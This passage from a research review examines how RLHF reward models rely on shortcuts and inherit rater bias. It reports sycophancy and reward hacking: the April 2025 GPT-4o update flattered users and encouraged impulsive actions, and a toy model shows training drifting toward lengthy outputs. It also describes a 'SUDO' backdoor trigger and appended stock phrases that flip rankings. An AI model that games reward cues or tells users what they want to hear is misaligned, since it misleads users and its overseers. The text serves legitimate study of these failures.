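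In the reward models that Zhao and colleagues trained, the score rose steeply with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly for the longest, which fits this reading. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that part of the correlation between reward and length is irreducible, because longer answers can contain more. Length is therefore a poor example of a purely spurious feature. It is more like the water behind a boat, which is often informative, than the ink on a skin lesion.

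That defence doesn't apply to the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is the more detailed one. The newer models also still respond to length in general. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, Fein and colleagues measured a rank correlation between length and score of 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the same model that penalised padding in mathematics, and 0.611 for DeBERTa.

### Hedging, answer order and agreement with the user

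Hedging is easier to isolate than length, because researchers can add a fixed phrase to any answer. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to questions from four collections covering mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and mixed reasoning. They argue that a good reward model should rank a confident correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a confident wrong one last.

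Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. The loss was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer models. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The content of the two answers had not changed, so this is a clean test of whether a model scores correctness above confident wording when the two conflict.

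The preference for confidence hardly depended on whether the answer was right, so it was of little use. Given the same correct answer with and without the hedging phrase, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version higher in 93 to 100% of cases on questions it ranked correctly, and in 87 to 100% on questions it got wrong. Among wrong answers, the models favoured the direct version over the hedged one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question collection, the exception being AllenAI-Llama-8B on the general-knowledge questions.

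The scores also depended on the order in which the user's question listed the possible answers. A feature of the prompt normally cancels out when two responses are compared, but here each response corresponds to a place in the list, so the order can favour one over the other. In one version, the researchers wrote the options into a sentence and compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last. For mathematics problems, the gap ranged from 4.4 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B to 37.2 for DeBERTa, with Skywork-Llama-8B at 24.3. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models favoured the first.

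On MMLU, a collection of academic questions, the gap for the newer models was only 1.8 to 3.3 points. This is probably because a bare number is hard to check without working through the problem, so other cues can influence the score more. Fein and colleagues did not test this explanation.

For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they added a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, by scoring the right option highest, so ignorance could not excuse a wrong choice afterwards. The models then behaved as follows:

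| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa agreed about equally often whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The other models distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones, but even the best gave up a correct answer in almost a quarter of cases. The DeBERTa figures need some caution, because a weak model gets some questions right by luck, and any change to the prompt could alter those answers.

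### The style of particular language models

Many preference data sets contain responses from language models, and each model has habits of phrasing. Fein and colleagues checked whether reward models respond to them. For a response y to a prompt x, they computed how probable a language model m found the text, per byte:

s_m = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

They then subtracted the median of the same quantity over the other models in a panel of ten. A positive result means the text is more typical of model m than of the rest. Across 4,800 responses, the rank correlation between this measure and the reward averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value for the five reward models. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4 to 16% of the variation in score rankings.

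The preference for text typical of one language model is weak and harder to interpret than the effect of hedging. If that model writes better answers than the others, a reward model that judged quality perfectly would also score its typical text higher. To show that the preference is a shortcut, researchers would have to rewrite the same content in the styles of different models and compare the scores.

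### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, approached the same problem from the training data. For each preference pair they measured

memorisation = P(correct order | pair in training data) − P(correct order | pair held out)

A pair's memorisation is how much more likely models are to rank it correctly after training on it, so probabilities of 0.9 with training on the pair and 0.3 without give a memorisation of 0.6. To estimate this, the researchers trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 and left out of five. They used a language model with one billion parameters, and a scaled-down run with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

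One data set, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs with responses from 21 language models. The other, called COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs, and all responses to a given prompt come from one model. The researchers labelled each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and checked which predicted memorisation.

The reward models mostly memorised pairs in which people had a clear preference. As the difference in people's ratings grew, the models did better on pairs they had trained on, but hardly better on pairs they had not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an obvious choice should follow from a general rule and leave memory free for the difficult cases. One possible reason is that the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens. In PRISM, the training objective may also partly explain the result, because it used the size of people's preferences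 directly. However, the COMMUNITY models showed the same pattern without that information.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written the responses. The reward models learned that some language models usually won, and memorised the pairs in which a usual loser had won. On unseen pairs in which the usually preferred model lost, accuracy dropped substantially. These results cover cases where the cue and the label disagree, so they are stronger evidence than Fein and colleagues' correlations that reward models respond to model style.

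In COMMUNITY, where identity could not help, an important predictor was whether a rater had no education beyond secondary school. These raters did not differ from the others in their English or their topics. Almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the data set's creators had aimed at people with less education. The reward models had apparently picked up something about how this group wrote prompts or chose answers, much as the chest X-ray models had picked up the hospital token.

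The models relied more on simple features (length, complexity and compliance with the request) when ranking unseen pairs than when ranking pairs from the training data. They generalised easily when people had chosen the longer answer, but had to memorise pairs in which people had chosen the shorter one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some in which the chosen answer was a single word. The network trained on Waterbirds similarly memorised its 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

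These associations don't prove what happens inside the models. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY, and five held-out runs per pair give a noisy estimate. But the pattern matches what the theory of margins predicts, and it comes from real human preferences rather than constructed conflicts.

### Small changes of wording

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines rankings that flip when the wording changes but the substance does not. The researchers took pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly and altered them in one of three ways.

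For paraphrases, they used the model's gradients to find the words that most influenced its score, had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, and repeated this until the ranking flipped. For stock phrases, they added a warning to the better response, such as that it might be harmful or misleading, and a reassurance to the worse one, such as that it was helpful and safe. The third alteration inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt, which reversed the preferences of a model whose training data had been deliberately poisoned to produce this effect.

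Paraphrases and stock phrases caused flips in all four reward models, including two recent Skywork models and one trained for safety. It is unknown how often an ordinary rewording would cause a flip, because the search for paraphrases continued until it succeeded and the main results cover only the successful cases. These paraphrases are more like adversarial perturbations than like the photo of a cow on a beach, because someone had to compute them for a particular model.

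The stock phrases are closer to a shortcut, since anyone can append them without access to the model. They arguably change the meaning, because a warning that an answer is misleading is a claim about the answer. But a reader who knew the facts would ignore the warning, and a reward model meant to judge truthfulness should too.

The two kinds of alteration also differed in how well they could be corrected. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small classifier using these features distinguished altered pairs from unaltered ones with more than 90% accuracy for most models. A learned correction based on the same features restored the right ranking for 81.3% of the pairs with stock phrases in Skywork-Llama-8B on a harmlessness test, but for only 20.5% of the paraphrased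 ones. The phrases seem to act through a few features that are easy to find, while the effect of a paraphrase is spread over many.

### When the content decides

Reward models do respond to content, and some judge it very well when style is held constant. In the clearest example, Puri and Prakash (2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*) tested Skywork-Llama-8B on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice about subjects such as medicine, money and law. The harmful advice was plausible, and the researchers matched the two answers for length and hedging. They also generated the answers in separate steps, so that the writer would not contrast their styles. The reward model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 pairs, by an average of 37 points.

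This is good evidence against the view that reward models score only surface features, but it corresponds to the normal comparisons in RM-Bench, not the hard ones. A model can judge content perfectly when no surface cue competes with it and still choose the wrong answer when a cue favours it. These models also recognise harmful advice more easily than a subtle factual or mathematical error. In RM-Bench, Skywork's 2024 model averaged 95.7% on safety and 54.5% on programming.

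The title refers to a different finding, that the content of the data in further training determined whether the reward model's preference reversed. Puri and Prakash trained the model on 1,000 extra pairs from one subject, and some versions learned to prefer harmful advice. A control version, trained only on pairs of sound medical answers with the politer one marked as better, did not. In both cases the angle between the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers shrank from about 28 degrees to about 4. Only the harmful training also turned the representation of harmful answers towards the direction that raises the score.

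The control is more relevant to shortcuts, because training on a surface feature alone weakened a preference for sound content that had seemed secure. After training on a thousand pairs that rewarded only politeness, the model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the 799 pairs, and in 22.2% of the medical ones. The average lead of the sound answer shrank from 37 points to 3. Part of this drop occurred because all the scores became less spread out, but even measured against that spread, the lead fell from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3.

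Standard tests gave little sign of such changes. After medical training, one version preferred harmful advice in 87.6% of pairs. It scored 78.5% on RewardBench 2, below the original's 83.8% but above the unmodified Skywork-Qwen-8B's 77.9%.

### Do larger and newer models rely on style less?

The RM-Bench results in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provide a fairly well-controlled test of the third prediction, because the models share a training procedure and differ mainly in size. Raw accuracy on the hard comparisons is not enough to test it, since a larger model may score higher just because it is better at evaluating content.

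A rough calculation separates the two. Suppose that the score gap between the right and the wrong answer varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that correctness adds c to the average gap, and that a more elaborate style adds s. Accuracy is then Φ(c) on normal comparisons, Φ(c + s) on easy ones and Φ(c − s) on hard ones, where Φ is again the share of the bell curve below a value. The last two equations give

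s = [Φ⁻¹(easy) − Φ⁻¹(hard)] / 2

For Skywork's 2024 model, c is 0.67 and s is 0.66, so style counted about as much as correctness. The last column below shows the ratio s/c:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 340B (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.6 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.8 |
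| Skywork V2 Qwen 1.7B (2025) | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 0.6 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 4B (2025) | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 0.5 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.4 |

Within the 2025 series, larger models relied less on style but still relied on it to some extent, which matches the third prediction. Most of the improvement came before the step from four to eight billion parameters. Size helped less consistently in the comparisons by Fein and colleagues. Skywork-Qwen-8B was less affected than the 0.6B model in the same series by hedging, wrong suggestions, and the position of the right option in multiple-choice mathematics. But it penalised padding slightly more, and when a mathematics problem listed its options in a sentence, their order changed the larger model's accuracy more (by 7.5 points against 4.4).

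The Skywork V2 model with 0.6 billion parameters came within two points of Nemotron, which has 340 billion, on the hard comparisons, so size is not the main difference between 2024 and 2025. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes much of the progress to the quality of its preference data. Broad training alone would probably have achieved less.

A reward model with the opposite bias can also score high on the hard comparisons. One model in the 2024 ranking, SOLAR-10.7B, scored 69.4% on them but only 57.5% on the easy ones, so it apparently gave plainer answers higher scores. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that scored answers on substance would do well on all three levels.

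Other evidence on newer models is more limited. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists five open models of seven or eight billion parameters that scored between 58.7% and 68.4% on RM-Bench's general-knowledge questions, no better than the leading models of 2024. Models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses new human prompts, than on its predecessor, but its overall score does not separate style from content. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which covers 27 reward models, found that models with higher scores on standard benchmarks are not reliably less socially biased. None of these results include the private reward models that the leading companies use.

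### Sizes of the measured effects

The rows below use different measures, so their values are not directly comparable. "Five models" means the DeBERTa model and the four newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested.

| Cue | Test | Size of effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correlation with the score (Singhal and colleagues) | 0.55 to 0.72 | Three from 2023 |
| Padding | Long instead of short correct answer against a wrong one (Fein and colleagues) | +34.2 points for the oldest, −7.5 to −25.0 for the others | Five models |
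| Length and formatting | Easy minus hard accuracy on RM-Bench | 42.4 points in 2024, 21.8 in 2025 | Skywork models with 8 billion parameters |
| Hedging | Hedged correct answer against a direct wrong one (Fein and colleagues) | Accuracy lower by 9.4 to 30.6 points | Five models |
| Order of options | Correct option first or last in a mathematics question (Fein and colleagues) | 4.4 to 37.2 points | Five models |
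| User's suggestion | Agreement with a wrong suggestion (Fein and colleagues) | 23.7 to 63.3% of questions | Five models |
| Style of a language model | Rank correlation with the score (Fein and colleagues) | 0.08 to 0.12 on average, up to 0.4 | Five models |
| Source of the response | Prediction of memorisation in PRISM (Verhoeven and colleagues) | Strongest of the features tested | One design with 1 billion parameters |
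| Stock phrases and paraphrases | Search for reversed rankings (*Preference Instability in Reward Models*) | Found in every model, frequency unknown | Four, one of them poisoned |

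## When the raters share the bias

Waterbirds labels each picture by the type of bird in it, so anyone can check that a classifier is wrong when it calls a duck pasted onto a forest a landbird. Labels in preference data record which answer a rater chose, and the rater may have chosen it because it was longer, sounded more certain or agreed with the user. A reward model that learns such a preference predicts its labels correctly. Experiments on correctly labeled pictures therefore reveal little about errors that come from the labels themselves.

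Label bias is a systematic difference between the labels in a data set and the quality that developers want them to measure. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) cite a medical case in which using health-care spending as a proxy for medical need produced racial disparities in how care was allocated. Even a model that predicted spending perfectly would have predicted need poorly. Enlarging a data set partly averages out raters' random mistakes, but not errors that are all in the same direction.

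The same paper shows bias passing from preference labels into a trained model. The task was to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the job that matched the stereotype. They trained reward models on these labels, then fine-tuned language models on the answers that the reward models scored highest. The more labels they altered, the more often these language models gave stereotyped advice. The effect extended to film recommendations, which the altered labels did not cover.

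### Dividing a length bonus into two parts

The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that raters who compare two equally good answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry score gap is the logarithm of the odds of being preferred, so a reward model that reproduces the raters exactly gives the longer answer a bonus of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Suppose the trained model gives the longer answer a 75% chance of being chosen. Its bonus is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. The raters' own preference accounts for 0.41 of this, and only the remaining 0.69 is a shortcut. A model that predicted 55% would have a bonus of 0.20 and would rely on length less than its raters do.

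A reward model with no shortcut can still train a policy to write longer answers, because removing the shortcut would leave the 0.41 in place. With β at 0.1, the best policy for that remaining bonus multiplies the starting odds of the longer answer by about 58, compared with about 59,000 for the full bonus.

An ordinary held-out test cannot separate the shortcut from the label bias, and neither can a conflict test if the raters who labelled the training data also decide which answer is correct. Three measurements on the same pairs of answers would be enough: the model's scores, the raters' choices, and a judgement of quality that doesn't depend on the raters, such as a checked calculation or an expert's review. The difference between the model's scores and the raters' choices measures the shortcut, and the difference between the raters' choices and the independent judgement measures the label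 bias.

### People and models on the same pairs

The pairs themselves need editing, because longer answers usually say more. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) create some pairs with the same content at different lengths and others with different content at the same length. They count a model as length-biased when it prefers the longer of two equally good answers, or a longer answer with worse content. In the illustration, this test would detect the full bonus of 1.10 but could not divide it, because no raters judge the edited pairs.

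Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did collect people's judgements. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models trained on the same public data scored the pairs.

The results for list formatting illustrate why people and models should be compared on the same pairs. On the edited pairs, the reward models preferred the formatted version 89.5% of the time, and people judging those pairs preferred it about as often. In a sample of the training data, raters chose the formatted answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was formatted. Most of the gap between the two percentages, which could be mistaken for a large shortcut, came from comparing different pairs.

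For jargon and vagueness, by contrast, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. This looks much more like a shortcut. For agreement with the user, people and reward models chose the more agreeable version at similar rates, near 50%, but they disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs, so similar overall rates do not prove that a model has learned what its raters wanted.

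These comparisons measure how often a model scores one version higher, but not by how much. A faithful model with a length bonus of 0.41 would score the longer of two equally good answers higher every time, even though raters choose it only 60% of the time. Comparing the average score gap with the log-odds of people's choices would avoid this. The people in the experiment had not labelled the training data, so some of the disagreement may be between them and the raters who did.

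### What "spurious" means in text

All of these calculations assume that someone knows whether length is part of quality. Nobody can remove the correctness from an answer and keep its wording, the way researchers can cut a bird out of a picture and keep the background. Natural language researchers have disagreed for years about which features of a text are spurious.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should predict the label by itself. The word "amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. For two labels, their condition is

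P(y = 1 | feature i is present) = 0.5, for every feature i

They treat any departure from this condition as spurious and model human bias as a filter that produces such departures. Suppose people start from balanced examples but discard a share r of the unfavourable reviews that contain "amazing". A remaining review that contains the word is then favourable with probability 1 / (2 − r), or about 67% if r is one half. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

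Gardner and colleagues concede that a program built to sort ordinary reviews would benefit from using the word, but their standard applies to tests of whether a machine understands language. It is also hard to know where the standard should stop. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends the argument from single words to some combinations of words, because a model that can exploit single words can also exploit those combinations.

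Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that correlation and dependence are different. His example uses short restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". If 80% of the pizza reviews are favourable and 80% of the sushi reviews are unfavourable, the word "pizza" predicts the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review doesn't change whether it is favourable, so the correlation is spurious in the usual sense.

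Conversely, a word can affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose that "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. "Delicious" then appears as often in unfavourable reviews as in favourable ones, which meets the condition set by Gardner and colleagues. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the meaning of every sentence that contains it. Eisenstein recommends looking for features that predict the label even though the label does not depend on them. Finding them requires knowledge of the subject, and he argues that any meaningful definition of "spurious" requires it too.

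The idea of changing one property and leaving everything else alone has a formal version in Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some property had the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to that property if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For example, a model that scores restaurant reviews should give the same result for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". The definition gives a clear test, but somebody must first choose the property. Veitch and colleagues describe a model that predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A predictor that ignored everything enthusiasm changes would also ignore the useful detail. Veitch and colleagues leave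 the analyst to decide whether a given dependence is spurious for the purpose.

The statistical check for invariance also depends on how the correlation between enthusiasm and helpfulness votes arose. If the type of product influences both, an invariant model's predictions must be unrelated to enthusiasm across all reviews. If the correlation comes purely from how someone selected the reviews, the predictions need only be unrelated to enthusiasm among reviews with the same label. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information, and preference datasets rarely record which explanation applies.

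*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label really does depend on many features that researchers call spurious, as it depends on "not" in a review. Neither the condition set by Gardner and colleagues nor counterfactual invariance suits such features. Several cues in preference data are of this kind, and whether they should count depends on the prompt:

| Cue | Should raise the score | Should not raise the score |
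|---|---|---|
| Length | The extra text contains steps that the user needs | The extra text repeats the answer |
| Polite tone | The user has asked for advice and may reject harsh criticism | The score is only for whether a proof is valid |
| Citations | The source supports the claim | The source is irrelevant to the claim |
| Agreement | The user is right | The user is wrong |

Gardner and colleagues' rule would treat all four cues as suspect wherever they predict raters' choices. It is reasonable to require invariance to repetition and to the tone of a verdict on a proof, but requiring it in the middle column would be a mistake.

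### Length, tone and citations

Raters' preference for length is usually modest. Raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of Zhao and colleagues' test pairs, which would correspond to a bonus of 0.32 if the answers were otherwise equal. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) studied a data set in which chosen answers were on average only about three words longer than rejected ones.

The preference for longer answers varies in strength between groups of raters. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where users compare answers to questions about scientific literature, reports a Bradley–Terry coefficient for length of 0.141. It compares this with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and 0.33 for Search Arena, which covers chatbots that search the web. These figures don't separate length from content, so they don't measure label bias alone.

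Tone is easier to separate from content. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took comments that blamed the poster and had a language model rewrite them to acknowledge the poster's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored higher on common measures of "social sycophancy", which are based on signs such as validation and indirect wording.

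In a preregistered experiment, 200 participants compared original and rewritten replies that both told the poster they were in the wrong. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the rewritten replies from language models 0.13 points higher. The human comments were often harsher before rewriting, which may explain the difference. Participants also expected that the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewritten replies, and the overall pattern held even among those who thought the poster was in the wrong.

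A preference for considerate wording is therefore not necessarily a rating error. If the score should reflect how useful the advice is, tone can be part of the core feature, because criticism that the poster ignores does little good. If the score should reflect only whether the verdict is right, the preference is label bias. The experiment measured what participants expected the poster to do, so it is weaker evidence that considerate wording actually makes advice more effective.

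Some raters reward citations that only make an answer look well supported, apparently without checking them closely. In *Search Arena* (2025), the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the accompanying claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A reward model that copied these choices would give irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as supporting ones without taking any shortcut.

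Other raters are more careful. SciArena's users preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. Length still influenced these judges, with an estimated effect of 21.4% on the win rate.

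The strict position works better for citations than for length. We should learn little about quality from a citation count alone, because what matters is whether each source supports its claim. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about words, whose meaning depends on the words they are combined with.

### Agreement with the user

Agreement with the user can become a shortcut even if raters never make a mistake. Suppose users are right in 80% of the prompts where they state a belief, and raters always choose the accurate answer. The agreeing answer then wins 80% of the time, so a reward model can predict most choices by rewarding agreement whether or not the belief is true. A model that does this will favor the inaccurate answer when the user is wrong.

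Much of the early evidence that raters themselves favour agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then used these features to predict which answer people preferred. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Both this and truthfulness made an answer more likely to be chosen, though no single feature shifted that probability by more than about six percentage points.

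That analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. In a second experiment, for each of 266 common misconceptions, crowd workers compared a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look up the facts, so some of their errors probably reflect a lack of knowledge more than a liking for agreement. Either cause can bias the labels, because the persuasive answer was always the false one.

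Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. A language model graded 41,783 examples from three collections of human preferences, judging both the validity of each claim and how far each answer endorsed it. The table gives the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one:

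| Type of claim | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three collections, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. The overall preference for agreement was weak, and part of it came from claims that deserved agreement. But Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred pushback.

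The way people give ratings may explain some of these differences. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions. Anthropic's crowd workers played the part of a user, and Community Alignment sampled raters in five countries to study differences in values. The collections also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rating procedure. The overall direction was the same when two other language models were used as graders, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of one grader.

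Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when biased choices produce a biased reward. They consider prompts that express a false belief, and pairs in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward advantage of agreement is

B = average of ln(P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred))

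Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correction, because a few falsehoods that raters firmly reject can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 and −4.60, so the average reward difference is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, in favour of correction.

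When Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models, the agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They attribute such results to the preferences in the data rather than to a failure of reward modelling. Their theorem supports this explanation for an ideal model with unlimited data. But their measurement includes no human choices between the same answers, so some of the advantage could come from a shortcut the reward models learned.

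They also conjecture that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception. Researchers could test this by having the prompt writers and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers.

Using AI systems as raters does not necessarily solve the problem. Gaebler and colleagues had three language models rank answers according to Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy. They estimated how much weight each model's rankings gave to various kinds of behaviour. Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy despite the constitution, Qwen's gave it a weight close to zero, and GPT-OSS's penalised it.

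### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a biased preference signal in a deployed product involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update over April 24 and 25 that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

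The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The checks before release also failed to stop the problem. Offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

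The user trial was weak in the way label bias predicts, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal measured. A model that had learned to please users would pass. The expert testers applied a different standard, and their impression turned out to be the better warning.

The case is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the new signal while keeping the other changes. It also gave no figures comparing users' ratings with reward scores on the same answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reward reproduced users' preference for agreement or exaggerated it.

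## What changes when a policy is trained against the score

During training, a policy learns to write more of whatever its reward model scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. An error that was rare in the test data can therefore become the policy's usual output. An image classifier that mislabels one picture in a thousand keeps that error rate until the supply of pictures changes, because the pictures don't adapt to the classifier. The nearest parallel among the image experiments is the gap in ImageNet-9 between the errors caused by an average background and those caused by a background chosen to mislead.

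*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the effect with a model that has three answers to a prompt. The model writes each of two reasonable answers 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The reward ranks the two reasonable answers correctly but scores the bad one highest. Reward and quality still correlate positively in the starting model's output because the bad answer is rare. Training then multiplies the odds of the bad answer by the exponential of its reward lead divided by β, the strength of the KL penalty. If the bad answer leads both others by at least 5β, the optimal policy writes it at least 75% of the time.

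Real reward models contain errors of this kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to score apologies highly and attributes a case of over-optimisation to this error.

### A toy model of over-optimisation

This illustrative model uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Each response has a quality q and a length l, both measured from the average. In the starting policy, q and l are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is q + l. Readers care about quality and dislike extreme lengths, so the true reward is q − 0.1l².

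This is a good reward model by the usual tests. Its score correlates with the true reward at about 0.70, and it ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, slightly more than the InstructGPT reward model did on held-out choices.

Let t be 1/β, so that a larger t means a weaker penalty and stronger training. The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(t(q + l)), apart from a constant. Multiplying a standard bell curve by exp(tq) moves its centre from 0 to t and leaves its width alone, and the same holds for length. Average quality and average length therefore both become t. The average of l² becomes 1 + t², which makes the average true reward

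t − 0.1(1 + t²)

The last column of the table gives the reward model's accuracy on pairs that the trained policy itself writes:

| Training strength t | Average score | Average true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 63% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 8 | 16 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 10 | 20 | −0.1 | 40% |
| 15 | 30 | −7.6 | 35% |

The true reward peaks at t = 5 and returns to its starting value at t = 10, while the score keeps rising. The reward model stays fixed throughout, but training changes the responses it scores. At a length of about 5, one more unit of length lowers the true reward as much as one more unit of quality raises it. The score counts both as gains, so it no longer helps identify the better of those responses, and at greater lengths it picks the better one less than half the time. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking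 with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves the general point that a known correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy places no constraint on outputs that the starting policy never produces.

The toy model predicts the direction of changes in real training better than their size. In the toy model, each feature moves in proportion to its covariance with the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a version of this rule on a small language model. They retrained a reward model to score headings, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources higher or lower. Before starting 54 runs of further training, they used samples from six policies that had already been through some reinforcement learning to forecast how each change would alter the policies' writing. The rule gave the right direction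 for all 20 changes on which its forecast was consistent, and explained 82% of the response in formatting and length after 200 steps.

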